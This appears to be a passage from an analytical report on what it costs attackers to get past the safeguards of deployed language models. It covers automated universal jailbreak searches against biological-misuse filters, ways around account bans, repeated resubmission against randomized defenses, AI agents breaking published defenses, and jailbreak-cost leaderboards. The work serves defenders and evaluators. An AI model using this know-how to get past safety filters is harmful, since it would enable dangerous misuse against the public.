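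Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, report figures for F from an automated search for universal jailbreaks against two deployed filters for biological misuse. Against Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guarded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025, the search took 660,000 queries and cost $330. Against the filter that screens prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5, it took 800,000 queries and cost $210. Human attackers had earlier spent about 3,700 hours on a version of Anthropic's filters, with prizes of up to $15,000, and found only one fully universal jailbreak.

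Spread over 1,000 successful uses, $330 comes to 33 cents each. But the figure leaves out the months of research behind the method and the cost of avoiding detection. The search triggers the filters many times, and Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans. If a service closed each account after 50 flagged requests and a search produced 300,000 flags, the attacker would need 6,000 accounts. Opening that many without attracting attention could easily cost more than the queries. The UK AI Security Institute, where the team works, therefore advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across their traffic as well as judging each interaction by itself.

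Slowing down an attacker protects a language model if someone is watching and can respond in time. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools because an alarm may bring someone in that time. But an attacker who uses a private copy of an open model to search for an attack, as Zou and colleagues did, sends nothing to the service until the attack is ready, so query limits and account bans affect only the final step.

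Defenders can also reduce u by discovering an attack and fixing the weakness. If the $330 attack succeeds only ten times before that happens, each success costs $33. In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, an AISI researcher thought preventing jailbreaks forever would probably be too hard. To the researcher, it seemed more feasible to make lasting access harder by noticing each new jailbreak and quickly training the model to resist it.

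### What another try is worth

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300. Davies and colleagues paid about a twentieth of a cent per query, so 100 tries would cost about five cents.

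An attacker gets these extra chances against a randomized defense just by resubmitting the same input, because the defense treats it differently each time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. They compared randomized smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise for every prediction, so that resubmitting an image always gets the same answer. The attacker resubmitted the same CIFAR-10 image and needed only one wrong answer. With repeated tries, the random version was less accurate than the fixed one in every setting they tested, including the usual vote among 100 noisy copies.

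A vote reduces the influence of luck but may not remove it. Suppose SmoothLLM uses ten copies and a suffix gets a harmful answer from each copy with probability 0.3. The attacker needs at least six harmful answers, which has a 4.7% chance of happening on each submission. A test that submits each attack once would make the defense look about 95% effective, but an attacker who keeps resubmitting has an even chance of success after about 15 submissions and a 99% chance after 100. With a vote among 100 copies, the chance per submission falls to about one in 100,000, but the defender has to run the model ten times as often for every request.

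The formula for repeated tries can also overstate the danger, because tries are often not independent or equally likely to succeed. If half of all requests have a 2% chance of success per try and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 tries succeed on only 43% of requests. The defender may also react, for example by closing an account after five failed attempts. The attacker then has about a 5% chance of success per account and needs 20 accounts to make 100 tries. But attackers who learn from each response can do better than the formula predicts, as OpenAI's experiment with step-by-step refinement showed.

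Fixing the randomness has a drawback too, because it gives an informed attacker a single target. Lucas and colleagues tested this on DiffPure, the diffusion model that cleans images before classification. Under one of AutoAttack's searches, accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two patterns used in turn. With three patterns, accuracy matched that of the fully random version. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, not the randomness.

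The accuracies are probably too high, since later attacks on DiffPure were much stronger. But the experiment suggests a compromise in which the system alternates between a few fixed patterns, limiting the attacker to a few different tries per image. The patterns must not depend on the image; otherwise, the attacker could change one unimportant pixel to get a new pattern and another try.

### Automated attack research

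Tramèr and colleagues believed in 2020 that nobody could automate the work of fitting an attack to each new defense. If that is true, expert labor is a large part of F. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. They collected 51 implementations of published image defenses and added 24 simplified ones from a course for people learning to test defenses. An agent received a defense's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it could change each image, and had to produce altered images. The defense counted as broken if its accuracy on them fell below half its original value.

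The first results appeared in March 2025. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from later that year, added newer models:

| Agent | Published defenses broken | Simplified defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

In the March version, the agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, far less than an hour of an expert's time.

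The agents often failed because they couldn't get a defense's code to work, not because the defense was robust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 published defenses to run in a form it could attack. It computed gradients for 22 of them and completed a working many-step attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't contain. Old and untidy code is poor protection because any improvement in programming ability weakens it.

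Obfuscated gradients were a more relevant obstacle. When a defense had them and the attack made no progress, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix, although researchers had published several in 2018. These models are all more than a year old, so their scores probably understate what agents can do today.

Agents can also improve the search algorithms themselves. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents developed new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods on tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection. Tuning the settings of existing methods also helped substantially. The researchers saw little potential for serious misuse, because the new attacks need the target's gradients and aren't dramatically stronger than earlier ones. But it is risky to judge the effort needed to break a defense by using a standard attack, since an agent may be able to reduce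 that effort by tuning the attack to the defense.

### Expert time against deployed safeguards

Attack research is becoming cheaper, but some deployed systems have become much harder to break. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experts and algorithms can still consistently get past the safeguards of leading models, but that developers have greatly increased the effort required.

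The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures this effort in working hours. AISI compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. In each case, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system, where a publicly known weakness worked, and more than seven hours on the second, which required a new jailbreak. AISI links such progress to additional layers of protection, including better safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

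The roughly 40-fold increase comes from comparing just two systems on one of the most heavily defended kinds of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, another talk about AISI's work, the speaker described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Models with public weights are even harder to protect, because users can remove their trained refusals with little effort, switch off any filters and keep the vulnerable version forever.

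AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and seven hours is less than the day of computing that Nasr and colleagues dismiss. None of these systems is secure by the strict standard. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, so the extra hours may stop many people. But a novice could also use a jailbreak that an expert has published, so it again matters how quickly developers notice and fix it.

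In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the attacker's cost in dollars for four models deployed in July 2026. The team, from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

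| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The low figures are better evidence than the high ones. An attacker with the same tools could expect to break Grok 4.5 for about $58, and a better method could only lower that. The $14,000 is a statistical estimate of the minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak with this random search, if one exists among the attacks it draws from. The test was static because Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the target's responses. An earlier adaptive search by Davies and colleagues cost $330 against the filters on an older Claude model. Claude Fable 5 may be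 much better protected, and ordinary attackers face account bans, but a static test can't show how much an adaptive attack would cost.

Newer models aren't always harder to break. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many or more in the other four areas. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attacks. It attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much effort developers put into their defenses.

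An attacker can also choose the target. If all four models could give the same harmful help, an attacker could get it from the least protected one for about $58, however well the other three were protected. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes this point about all the models an attacker can reach. A safeguard that makes one model expensive to break therefore protects mainly against harm that less protected models can't yet help with.

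That advantage is temporary, because developing a model with any given ability gets cheaper over time. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can still delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and easy to obtain. Governments and companies can use that time to strengthen other protections, such as defenses against the misuse itself.
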